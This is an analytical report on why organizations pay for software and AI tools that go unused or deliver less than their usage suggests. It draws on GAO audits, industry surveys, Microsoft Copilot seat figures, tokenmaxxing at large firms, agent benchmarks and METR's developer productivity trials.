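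The Department of Agriculture had 122,728 Salesforce licenses, costing about $42 million, but could not identify which Salesforce products its staff used most. The Department of Energy reported 177,953 licenses for a group of Microsoft products but could not say how many were for each product. Six agencies told GAO they could not give prices for individual products because the supplier had not priced them separately. Agencies also recorded what was probably the same product under different names. As a result, GAO could rank suppliers across the government's 24 largest agencies but could not say which products were the most widely used or cost the most.

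License counts can also be misleading without prices. In May 2022, Energy added 203 Microsoft licenses and gave up 4,400, yet its bill rose by $1.51 million. The audit doesn't explain why, but the new licenses may have been much more expensive than the old ones.

### Reported savings and the case of Veterans Affairs

Agencies that manage their licenses do seem to save money. By the 2024 audit, agencies had reported about $2.1 billion in savings since 2014. *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2026), a statement to Congress by a GAO director, gives a later total of $4.6 billion, which GAO had reported in May 2025. That averages about $400 million a year. The agencies calculated these savings themselves, and each figure depends on what the agency would have bought without the review, so an agency can report a saving from canceling a purchase it would never have completed.

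GAO examined license management in 2014 and made 136 recommendations, of which agencies had implemented 133 by October 2023. Veterans Affairs had implemented all six addressed to it, including one to regularly track a comprehensive inventory, but the 2024 audit still rated it "not met" on both checks. An agency can satisfy an auditor once by writing a policy or building an inventory, and then stop counting its licenses.

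Agencies could again buy licenses they never use. GAO made 18 recommendations in 2024, two for each agency, and by early 2026 no agency had fully implemented any of them. Six were partially addressed and 12 were still open. Several agencies had written new procedures but could not show that they used them. The Justice Department, for instance, had evidence that it tracked its Oracle licenses but none for its other main suppliers.

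Veterans Affairs planned to spend about $985 million on software in fiscal year 2025. Harris reports that by March 2026 the department had assessed its use of its 15 most widely used licenses and begun moving them to department-wide agreements. It had also drafted a new policy and purchasing guidance, and it planned to launch a basic central inventory later that month. But nobody had yet approved the policy or the guidance, and the department still had no working procedures for either check.

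The department forecast that buying only the licenses it needed from one supplier would avoid $136 million in costs from fiscal year 2025 through 2029. That would average about $27 million a year, or nearly 3% of its planned software spending in 2025.

### Industry estimates

Estimates of how much software goes unused come mostly from companies with something to sell. *License To Waste* (Greenspan, 2003) reports a December 2002 survey of 631 companies by Gartner, a technology advisory firm. Gartner found that nearly 42% of licenses went unused and estimated that companies had spent $1.27 billion on unused customer relationship management software. The survey relied on companies' own answers, and many of them were probably guessing, since nine federal agencies could not tell auditors how many licenses they used.

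The same article cites a Morgan Stanley survey in which only 12% of 300 chief information officers reported having any unused customer-management licenses. If 42% of such licenses were idle, far more than 12% of buyers should have had some. Some of the executives surveyed may not have owned the software, and others may not have known about unused licenses or wanted to report them.

The software company 1E used a better method because it examined computers instead of asking managers. CIO Insight's *Why Costly Enterprise Software Goes Unused* (2016) reports that 1E studied more than 1,800 programs and 3.6 million users at 129 organizations over four years. More than a third of the software went unused, ranging from 18% in pharmaceuticals to 47% in education. 1E estimated the waste in the United States at over $30 billion a year, or $259 per desktop.

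1E had a commercial interest in a high number, since one of its executives used the results to recommend automated removal of unused software. The 129 organizations may not have been typical of American business, so the national total is much less reliable than the count itself. The count also misses licenses for software that was never installed. Based on these estimates, shelfware is probably common, but they are too weak to supply a normal rate that an organization could apply to itself. Veterans Affairs listed 1E among its five most-installed suppliers but could not show how many of its licenses were in use.

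### Why organizations buy more than they use

Volume discounts can make it rational to buy seats (licenses for individual users) that nobody needs. Suppose a company has 700 people who need a program, and the supplier charges $30 a seat per month, or $20 a seat for an order of at least 1,000. The company would pay $21,000 a month for 700 seats but $20,000 for 1,000, so it saves money by taking 300 spare ones. But if only 500 people end up using the program, the company is paying $20,000 a month when 500 seats would have cost $15,000. Gartner blamed much of the unused software it found on discounts and on buyers' hopes that their companies would grow into the extra licenses.

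According to the 2024 audit, an enterprise license may require the buyer to pay for every employee or workstation, regardless of use. Such a contract is simpler to administer, but it gives the buyer no immediate reason to count users, because the bill is the same however many there are.

Responsibility for the records is usually split as well. Purchasing staff negotiate the contract, IT staff manage the accounts, and department heads know who has changed jobs. An employee may leave in March, lose access in April and remain on the license bill until someone renews the contract. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because nobody is responsible for comparing the lists. Suppliers conduct a review called a true-up to check whether the customer has installed more than it paid for. A "true-down" checks whether the customer needs fewer licenses. True-ups are more common, according to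 Harris, which is unsurprising because a supplier earns nothing by finding idle licenses.

Sales commissions affect when customers buy and at what price. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied deals at a leading enterprise software vendor whose commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter, so the same deal could earn a salesperson much more in one quarter than in the next. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close. This mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

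Such a discount may benefit the customer, but it often comes with a deadline. A company that needs 500 seats now and might need 800 next year has a reason to buy all 800 before the offer ends. Larkin did not measure whether customers used what they bought, so this link between commissions and shelfware is plausible but unproven.

Buyers also face deadlines. US federal agencies, for example, generally lose money that they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal procurement spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Major IT projects bought at the end of the year had substantially lower official quality ratings than those bought earlier.

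Ratings of large IT projects don't measure how many licenses sit idle, and projects bought late in the year might differ from earlier ones in other ways. Liebman and Mahoney therefore also looked at the Justice Department, which could carry unused money forward for IT, and found that its IT spending rose much less at the end of the year. This supports their view that expiring budgets cause the rush. Looser budget rules might not eliminate unused licenses, however, since Justice was also one of the nine agencies that had not completed GAO's checks in 2024.

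### Cost per active user

An organization that has both counts can turn them into a price:

cost per active user = seat price ÷ share of seats in use.

If a seat costs $30 a month and people use 60% of the seats, each active user costs $30 ÷ 0.6 = $50 a month. At 90% use the figure is about $33, and at 20% it is $150. Comparing the benefit per user with the $30 list price therefore overstates the return whenever some seats are idle. In the discount example above, 1,000 seats at $20 with 700 users cost about $29 per active user, slightly less than the undiscounted price. With 500 users, the cost per active user is $40.

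The cost per active user depends on what counts as active. If each seat costs $30, and 60% of seat holders open the program at least once a month but only 20% use it every week, the contract costs $50 per monthly user and $150 per weekly user. The organization should choose the definition before it sees the usage data, and should base it on how often the job requires the program, since accountants who open a tax program only in March may be using it fully.

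Aiming to use 100% of licenses would also be a mistake. Spare licenses have option value because the organization might need them. Nigel Pendse, an analyst whom Greenspan quotes, called modest levels of shelfware "normal and reasonable" but criticized companies that had deployed only 56% of the licenses they bought for one kind of data-analysis software.

A company can estimate how much spare capacity is worthwhile. Suppose a spare seat costs $20 a month when bought in a large order and $30 when added later. On price alone, the spare seat is worth holding only if the chance of needing it in a given month exceeds two-thirds (20 ÷ 30). If a new employee would also lose $50 of work while waiting for access, not having a seat when one is needed costs $80, and the spare is worth holding if the chance exceeds one-quarter (20 ÷ 80). This reasoning can justify a reserve that someone has estimated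 and reviews at renewal, but not 1,800 idle licenses that the hospital doesn't know it has.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook and can increasingly carry out multi-step tasks. Microsoft sells it by the seat, so customers can again buy licenses that go unused. In October 2025, nearly two years after the launch, Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that the company still had not disclosed Copilot sales. Microsoft had given only a total of 150 million monthly users for a family of products that included its coding and security assistants.

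Microsoft released its first figure for paid Copilot seats, 15 million, in January 2026. That was 3.3% of the 450 million paid seats for Microsoft 365, its office suite (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). The list price was $30 a month, though Microsoft had recently been offering discounts. On its April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported over 20 million Copilot seats. By July the number exceeded 30 million, a share of about 6.5%, according to *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). The same article suggested that year-end discounts might have helped.

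That July total is the latest available. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that Microsoft disclosed no new Copilot user numbers in October, though Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, puts paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million that month.

The amount of Copilot shelfware depends on how many of the 30 million paid seats people use. The low share of Microsoft's customers who have a seat is not evidence of shelfware, because employers pay nothing for Copilot seats they haven't bought. Microsoft does not publish how many paid seats are in use, but it has published growth rates for daily users. In January it reported that daily users had increased tenfold in a year (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats*, 2026), and in October that they had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year.

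A growth rate is almost no help in estimating idle seats without a starting number. A 50% rise in daily users could be from 2 million to 3 million, which is 10% of 30 million seats, or from 14 million to 21 million, which is 70%. At the list price, each daily user would cost $300 a month in the first case and about $43 in the second. The average price customers pay after discounts is also unpublished.

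In April, Microsoft said that weekly engagement with Copilot was "at the same level as Outlook", its email program, but it did not define engagement on the call. If it meant that Copilot users return to it as often as Outlook users return to their email, the claim could be true even if millions of seat holders had never tried Copilot. Some government trials have published usage figures, but their participants may be keener than the average seat holder.

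The missing figure matters more when orders are large. Microsoft reported in April that Accenture had over 740,000 seats and that Bayer, Johnson & Johnson, Mercedes and Roche had each committed to 90,000 or more. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats rose more than eightfold in the year to October. A company that buys this many seats probably hasn't checked whether each employee has a use for the product. It can still count its own active users, regardless of what Microsoft publishes, and move or cancel idle seats when the contract allows.

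Bundles have returned too. Microsoft now sells a license called E7 that combines Copilot with security products, its existing office suite and software for managing AI agents. Millward reports that E7 has millions of paid seats. A company that buys E7 may struggle to work out what Copilot costs and how much it would save by dropping Copilot, just as Agriculture did with its Salesforce products.

### Paying by use

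When a supplier charges for an agent purely by use, often through credits that the customer spends as the agent works, the customer doesn't pay for idle seats. The supplier also has to meter use to bill for it, so the customer gets, without extra work, one of the counts that federal agencies struggled to produce.

Many customers pay for both seats and consumption. Microsoft described a shift from seats to "seats plus consumption" in its business applications, and nearly 60% of its customer-service clients were already buying usage-based credits. Microsoft scheduled usage-based billing to begin by default on December 1, 2026 for Copilot Business, which it sells to organizations with up to 300 seats. It set an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. A small firm on this plan can have idle seats while its usage bill grows.

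Prepaid commitments can bring back shelfware even when there are no seats. A supplier may offer a discount to a customer that promises to buy a certain amount over a year. Suppose a company pays $80,000 in advance for credits that would normally cost $100,000, and uses 60% of them before they expire. It has paid $80,000 for work that would have cost $60,000 on demand. The formula for seats applies here too, so each credit used, normally priced at $1, has cost $0.80 ÷ 0.6, or $1.33. This commitment saves money only if the company uses more than 80% of it.

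Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results list $677 billion that commercial customers had committed by contract but the company had not yet recognized as revenue. Most of the services are not yet due, and the total includes ordinary subscriptions, so it doesn't measure waste. It also isn't typical of business customers, because OpenAI alone accounted for 45% of the backlog in January, when it stood at $625 billion, according to Foley. The figure does show that customers can be billed by use and still commit years ahead.

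Expiring credits also create the same pressure to spend as an expiring budget. A manager with $40,000 of credits left in December can let them lapse and explain why, or find something for the agents to do. Unused seats show up in a count, but credits spent on unnecessary tasks look like demand and may justify a larger commitment next year. A contract that lets the customer carry credits forward would reduce this pressure, as would a first commitment well below expected use.

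An agent can also keep costing money after people lose interest in it. If a team sets one up to write weekly market summaries and then stops reading them, the agent may keep running and the supplier will keep charging. Microsoft reported in July that customers had registered 40 million agents with its management software, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked how many of them were doing useful work.

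## Usage counts mistaken for benefits

Usage is the easiest thing to report about new software. Usage measures count activity, such as logins, active users, tokens or tasks run. The software usually records them automatically, and they are available in the first week. They also tend to rise as more people get access, so managers can easily mistake them for a sign that the investment is working.

Use is a necessary link in Soh and Markus's chain, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit. The retailer's planners could run 500 forecasts a month, which would look excellent in a usage report, and still order the same stock as before.

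### Use and results in eight hospitals

There is good evidence that use matters. In *Performance Impacts of Information Technology*, Devaraj and Kohli (2003) argued that earlier studies had missed the effects of IT because they looked at spending rather than use. They followed eight hospitals in one American health system for 36 months. All eight had decision support software, which clinicians use to compare the results of different treatments and administrators use to check whether insurers' payments cover the cost of care.

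*Judging Performance Impact of IT* (2003), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, lists three usage measures: the number of reports people ran, the computer processing time they used, and the number of records behind each report. Devaraj and Kohli compared these with patient deaths, revenue per admission and revenue per day, allowing for differences in patients and staffing. Heavier use was associated with fewer deaths and higher revenue. Ten more reports a month were associated with over $140 more revenue per patient.

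The method was stronger than a simple comparison of hospitals. According to Xu's university seminar summary, *Week 13_Devaraj and Kohli (2003)*, the usage figures came from a computer log, and the analysis used fixed effects, which compare each hospital with itself in other months. A permanent difference, such as one hospital being in a richer town, therefore could not produce the result. The researchers also ran a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict another. This test can show whether good results were leading to more use rather than the reverse.

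These methods can't fully rule out a cause that changes over time. For example, a new finance director might request more reports and also renegotiate contracts with insurers, so revenue would rise alongside use even if nobody read the reports. The eight hospitals also belonged to one organization, and the study measured revenue rather than profit. The $140 figure can't be extended indefinitely, because a thousand more reports would then bring in an implausible $14,000 per patient. Kohli cautioned in the release that people had to turn the analysis into action on the hospital floor.

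Jeyaraj and Sabherwal (2015), in *Information Technology Impacts on Firm Performance*, combined 303 studies and found a stronger link between IT investment and business value in studies that considered adoption and use. *CDSS in DKA Linked to Shorter Stays and Lower Mortality* describes a more recent hospital study of 345 episodes of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Greater use of the hospital's decision software was associated with shorter stays, and any use was associated with fewer deaths, but use had no significant association with readmissions. Software use may improve some results and not others, so an organization has to check each benefit separately.

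### How much and how

Burton-Jones and Straub (2006), in *Reconceptualizing System Usage*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to what they were counting. They found 14 broad kinds of usage measure in 48 earlier articles. Some studies of individual workers had concluded that use raised performance, others that it lowered it, and others that it made no difference. Burton-Jones and Straub defined use as a person employing features of a system to perform a task. A "lean" measure, such as hours of use, leaves out most of this, while a "rich" one covers the person's engagement, the features involved or the part of the task they support.

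They tested the difference on accounting students who had up to 90 minutes to build an Excel spreadsheet for deciding how to finance a purchase. The task was part of an exam, and independent markers scored the work. Afterward, 171 students gave usable answers about how long they had spent, how absorbed they had been, and how much they had used the features that mattered for the analysis.

Time spent explained about 9% of the variation in marks, and students who took 20 minutes longer scored, on average, between four and five points lower out of 100. Absorption explained 18% of the variation and use of the relevant features 22%, both in the expected direction. Together they explained 26%. The negative result for time is more likely to mean that weaker students needed longer than that Excel made students worse at finance, though Burton-Jones and Straub declined to read much into it. Someone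 who had data only on time spent might have concluded that Excel did harm.

The richer measures were also flawed, because one question asked whether students had used features that helped them reach insightful conclusions, which comes close to asking whether they had done well. To guard against this, the researchers had independent coders rate screen recordings of 46 students, and the results were stronger. Still, the study covered one short task in one course, and about three-quarters of the variation in marks remained unexplained.

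A law firm that uses an AI agent to review contracts could count how many contracts its lawyers upload, but it would learn more from how often they use the agent to find departures from the firm's standard terms, if that is the part of the job that takes skill. Firms have rarely measured use this way. Burton-Jones and Straub cite a review of 31 widely used IT metrics in which only two measured use, and both measured its duration.

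### When people have no choice

Usage counts are least informative when employees have to use the system. In *A Partial Test and Development of DeLone and McLean's Model*, Seddon and Kiew studied 104 users of a compulsory university accounting system. They argued that use is a reasonable stand-in for usefulness only when people can choose whether to use a system, because hours spent on a compulsory one are weak evidence of whether it helps.

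Usage can rise because the system has become worse. If clerks enter 2,000 invoices a month at three minutes each, they use the system for 100 hours. If a clumsy redesign raises the time to five minutes, they use it for 167 hours, an increase of two-thirds for the same number of invoices.

Seddon and Kiew asked people how useful the system was instead of measuring how much they used it. This avoids the problem with compulsory use, but they found that people rate a system as more useful when its task is important, whatever the system's quality. Even poor payroll software would probably get a high score, because paying people is important.

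### Tokenmaxxing

Employees may also be free in principle to ignore a tool but know that their managers are counting how much they use it. This happened with AI at some technology companies, where using as many tokens as possible became known as tokenmaxxing. Meta held an internal competition that rewarded token use, according to the Associated Press report *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Amazon had an internal leaderboard for AI use.

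A reward of this kind can ruin a measure that used to work. Suppose a company starts counting tokens. In one month, one engineer uses 10 million tokens and finishes ten good pieces of work, while another uses 5 million and finishes five. Token use matches output, so the company publishes a ranking. The second engineer then sets agents to rewrite old documentation every night, reaches 20 million tokens a month and still finishes five pieces of work. The less productive engineer now leads the ranking, and the company pays for four times as many tokens for the same output from that person. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target.

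In June 2026, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping employees' AI use and that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. The AT&T story is second-hand, from The Information, and Constantin describes Meta's limits as "reportedly" in place.

Amazon's change of direction is better documented because the company revised its written guidance for software engineers in October. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, links the revision to the closure of the leaderboard over tokenmaxxing. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), Amazon still thinks token use, adoption and code activity may be useful signals, but warns that making them targets may add cost or complexity. It wants engineers to judge AI by results for customers, the business and their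 teams. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, adds that the guidance tells employees to embrace AI but recognize when it doesn't help.

Much of the rest is opinion or anecdote. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which benefits when companies use more tokens, said that something was wrong if an engineer who was paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software, said that American businesses were privately "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value, but O'Brien's account names no such business. Neither statement is good evidence of what companies did or what they got for it.

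The retreat shows that bills had become uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the tokens were wasted. O'Brien reports rising costs without a similar rise in productivity but gives no productivity figures for any company. The claim about costs is easier to believe. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told O'Brien that token costs at many large clients were doubling almost every other month, and gave the example of 20,000 developers at $200 each per month. That is $4 million a month, and doubling every two months would raise it to $256 million a month after a year. Constantin reports that agents that call a model repeatedly had tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token collapsed.

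A cap on tokens controls the bill, but like the leaderboard, it treats all tokens the same regardless of what they are used for. An engineer near the limit may abandon a difficult repair and keep an agent that drafts routine emails. Wang complained specifically that people were using expensive models for jobs that cheaper ones could do. A company can fix that by sending easy requests to a cheaper model, which reduces the bill without reducing the token count.

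Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared counting tokens to software companies' old mistake of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote. By that measure, a programmer who replaces 300 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has negative output.

### Agents that generate their own usage

People who keep returning to an optional program probably find it worth their time. This is why Seddon and Kiew accepted voluntary use as a reasonable proxy for usefulness. The assumption does not hold for agents, because an agent can start on a schedule, pass parts of a job to other agents and retry whatever fails, and all of this activity counts as usage.

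An agent's usage can also rise because it is failing more often. An agent that retries each job until the output passes an automatic check needs 1/p attempts per job on average, if each attempt independently has the same chance p of passing. With 100 jobs a day and an 80% chance of passing, it makes about 125 attempts a day. If a model update lowers the chance to 40%, usage doubles to about 250 attempts a day for the same 100 finished jobs.

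An organization can instead count the choices people still make about an agent, such as how often staff give it a second job of the same kind when they could have done it another way, or how often they use its output. A department that keeps an agent running on its own budget is also making a choice, but that choice is weak evidence of benefit if nobody reviews the bill. These counts also become worthless if managers start rewarding staff for them.

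### Tasks, messages and benchmark scores

The Star's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026) reports that a field called "tokenomics" has emerged to measure the return on AI spending. Organizations that stop using token counts as a measure usually want another metric, and the obvious candidates are tasks completed, messages handled and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

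Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, separate three levels of evaluation that help to place these candidates:

| Level | Question | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Does the agent reach a result that someone can check? | Full or partial completion, recovery from errors |
| System efficiency | What resources does it take? | Time, memory, tokens, retries, cost |
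| Organizational value | Does work improve after counting everything needed to run the agent? | Service results, quality of decisions, human effort, harm from errors |

Token counts belong to the second level, and benchmark scores to the first. Evidence at either level does not establish organizational value.

Salman and colleagues tested two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on the first two levels. Both ran on the same small OpenAI model from 2024, so their success rates don't show what the best agents can do now. OpenClaw fully completed 31 of 100 tasks and NanoBot 25, a difference that could be due to chance. On a subset of 23 tasks that the researchers examined more closely, each system completed six, but OpenClaw took about three times as long and used about 19 times as much memory, differences that the completion counts don't show.

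Low resource use can also be mistaken for a benefit. NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw with no more time or memory on 18 of the 23 tasks. But both systems failed ten of those 18, where NanoBot's only advantage was using less time or memory.

A benchmark score also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenClaw completed 53% of the short tasks and 14% of the long ones. If a fifth of a company's work resembled the short tasks and the rest resembled the long ones, those rates would give about 22%, compared with OpenClaw's 31% overall. The scores were also not very stable. Of the 23 tasks that appeared in both sets of results, OpenClaw's outcome differed on eight and NanoBot's on ten. The records do not show why. One person did all the scoring and knew which system was which. An organization using such scores should run each task several times and hide the system's name from the scorer.

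Completed tasks in real work are a better measure, but a supplier or project team can greatly change the count by choosing how to define a task. One customer's refund could count as one task, or as four if looking up the order, checking the policy, issuing the refund and sending an email each count as a task. The agent may also handle the easy cases and leave the hard ones to staff, so 70% of cases can be much less than 70% of the work.

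The number of messages handled is a worse measure, because good service often needs fewer messages. A support agent that resolves 200 customers' problems in two messages each handles 400 messages. If it gets confused and each exchange takes six messages, it handles 1,200. A customer who gives up and cancels the account may also count as handled. A better measure is the number of customers whose problem was solved and who did not return with it within, say, two weeks, compared with how staff did on similar cases.

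### Money values by assumption

Some evaluators try to measure monetary value directly. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues work for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. Their 2025 paper, *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, proposes 11 measures meant to apply to any agent. The last, "business impact efficiency", divides the money value of an improvement by the agent's operating cost, so an agent that saves $15,000 and costs $300 scores 50.

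The formula is sensible, but the researchers assumed the money values in their experiment. They set one percentage point of audit accuracy at $1,000, one point of marketing conversion (the share of people who go on to buy) at $800, an hour of legal review at $150, and one point of customer-service resolution at $500. They also simulated the 3,000 tasks. A program drew the results from distributions they had chosen for each type of agent, and no agent performed any of the tasks.

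In one finance result, a "hybrid" agent, which combines several ways of working, supposedly improved audit accuracy by 15.12 points at a cost of about $367. The estimated return depends on the dollar value assigned to each point. At $1,000 a point, the benefit is $15,120, about 41 times the cost. At $100 a point, it is about four times the cost, and below roughly $24 a point, the agent would lose money. A point of accuracy may be worth millions to a bank with large errors and almost nothing to a small firm whose accounts are already clean.

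AlShikh and colleagues also say that the hybrid agent had the highest average business impact efficiency, but in their own table it averages 35.8 over the five kinds of work, below the 36.1 of an agent designed around heavy use of external tools. The gap is trivial, and because the data are simulated, even a large one would only have reflected the starting assumptions. AlShikh and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs testing with real agents and human evaluators. A company could still use the formula if it replaced the assumed prices with its own records, for example by working out what past audit errors had cost it.

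### What low use can rule out

Usage measures are still worth collecting because they cost little and arrive months before financial results. A sudden drop in use can alert a company to a broken connection or a bad update. Very low use can also rule out a large benefit, if people are free to choose the tool and the benefit depends on their using it.

If 1,000 employees have access to an optional research assistant and 30 of them use it, a company can work out the most time it could be saving. Even at a generous estimate of five hours saved per user each week, the total would be 150 of the workforce's 40,000 weekly hours, or about 0.4%. The company can therefore reject a claim that the tool has made the workforce 10% more productive without running an experiment. High use doesn't prove that a tool is beneficial, because 900 people can use it every day and gain nothing.

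The calculation needs an honest estimate of the most that one user could gain. A fraud investigator who opens a program twice a year may prevent a loss many times larger than the program's cost, and one analyst's report may help 200 colleagues who never log in. Low use also doesn't prove that a tool is useless. As Seddon and Kiew point out, people may have had more urgent things to do, so the company should find out why they didn't use the tool before it cancels the contract.

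An agent that runs in the background may have no users to count, but the same reasoning works with its accepted output. If an insurer settles 10,000 claims a month and its agent has contributed to only 40 of them, the agent can't have caused a large fall in the average settlement time. The insurer could also record each department's monthly figures for claims handled by the agent, settlement time and customer appeals. After a year or two, it could compare each department with itself over time, as Devaraj and Kohli did with hospitals. The comparison would be much less trustworthy if managers had been rewarding departments for using the agent.

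## Time saved that does not become output or money

Once people are using a system, its supporters usually point to the time it saves. Time savings are easy to picture and easy to express in money by multiplying hours by a wage. Suppose an AI agent drafts a sales report that used to take an analyst an hour. If the analyst spends 20 minutes checking and correcting the draft, the saving is 40 minutes. If 15 of those minutes go to work the company values and the other 25 are lost between meetings, the company gains only the 15 minutes. If the original hour was an overestimate, the gain is smaller still.

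### What developers forecast, felt and recorded

People may be poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Because they fixed the tasks in advance, longer code or smaller updates could not count as extra output, as they could in earlier studies that counted lines or updates.

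Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers also reported the times behind the 19% figure, but there is more reason to trust those times than their estimates of AI's effect. To log a time, they only had to remember how long they had just spent on a task, whereas to judge the effect of AI, they had to imagine the same task without it. METR could also check their working patterns against screen recordings.

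The result's confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The setting was also unusual, because the developers knew their large, mature projects very well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to other work or to later models. The trial used tools from February to June 2025, which are far weaker than current ones.

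### Why the trial became harder to run

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that both groups now appeared to be faster with AI, although neither result rules out no effect:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
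|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR doesn't trust the later estimates because developers had come to rely on AI, and more refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

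Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it, so the measured saving would be about 8%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made it hard to tell how long each took. METR (2026) concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup and only very weak evidence of its size.

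A company will face the same difficulty if it doesn't measure its baseline until after it deploys the agent. Once staff have organized their work around an agent, they may resist giving it up for a comparison, and they may perform worse without it than they did before they had it.

### Later estimates of the speedup

METR has since tried methods that don't require people to give up AI. In one study, METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of sessions that seven of its technical staff had with Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful work. Dividing this by the time staff spent gave ratios of about 1.5 to 13.

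The study treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the staff's productivity gains because people use the agent where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their day. The language model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's. In a check of eight code updates, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that the staff member would not otherwise have done. If an agent builds a tool that would have taken a person 20 hours, the estimate can count 20 hours saved even if nobody would have spent that time building it.

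METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about value as well as speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to look at published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

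A newer design compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This design measures the gain from a better model rather than from having AI at all.

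An 11-week METR study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also points to a large effect. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it.

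The slowdown from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how current agents affect developers' speed. They probably save experienced developers time, perhaps a great deal, but none of these later results comes from a randomized comparison of work with and without agents. The gap between felt and measured savings is still a reason for caution, although it comes from only 16 people and METR knew of no other study that had collected both figures for the same group.

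### From faster tasks to more output

A large saving on one task can have a small effect on total output. METR (2026) uses an estimate that AI cuts the time needed for the tasks people bring to Claude by 80%, which makes those tasks five times as fast. If the affected share of work has a weight of 0.11, a standard economic approximation gives an output gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or around 17%.

Even the 17% figure depends on people being able to profitably do more of whatever has become faster. If they keep the same mix of work, an 80% cut in the time spent on tasks that take up 11% of a 40-hour week frees about three and a half hours, or 9% of the week. METR thinks 17% is probably also too high because people tend to use AI for the tasks where it saves the most time.

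Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In the simplest model, if coding took half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, the researcher's output would rise by a factor of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. AI code may also be wordier. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. With that figure, a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code gives an increase in output by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's best guess is a factor of about 2.5, though some colleagues disagree with the approach.

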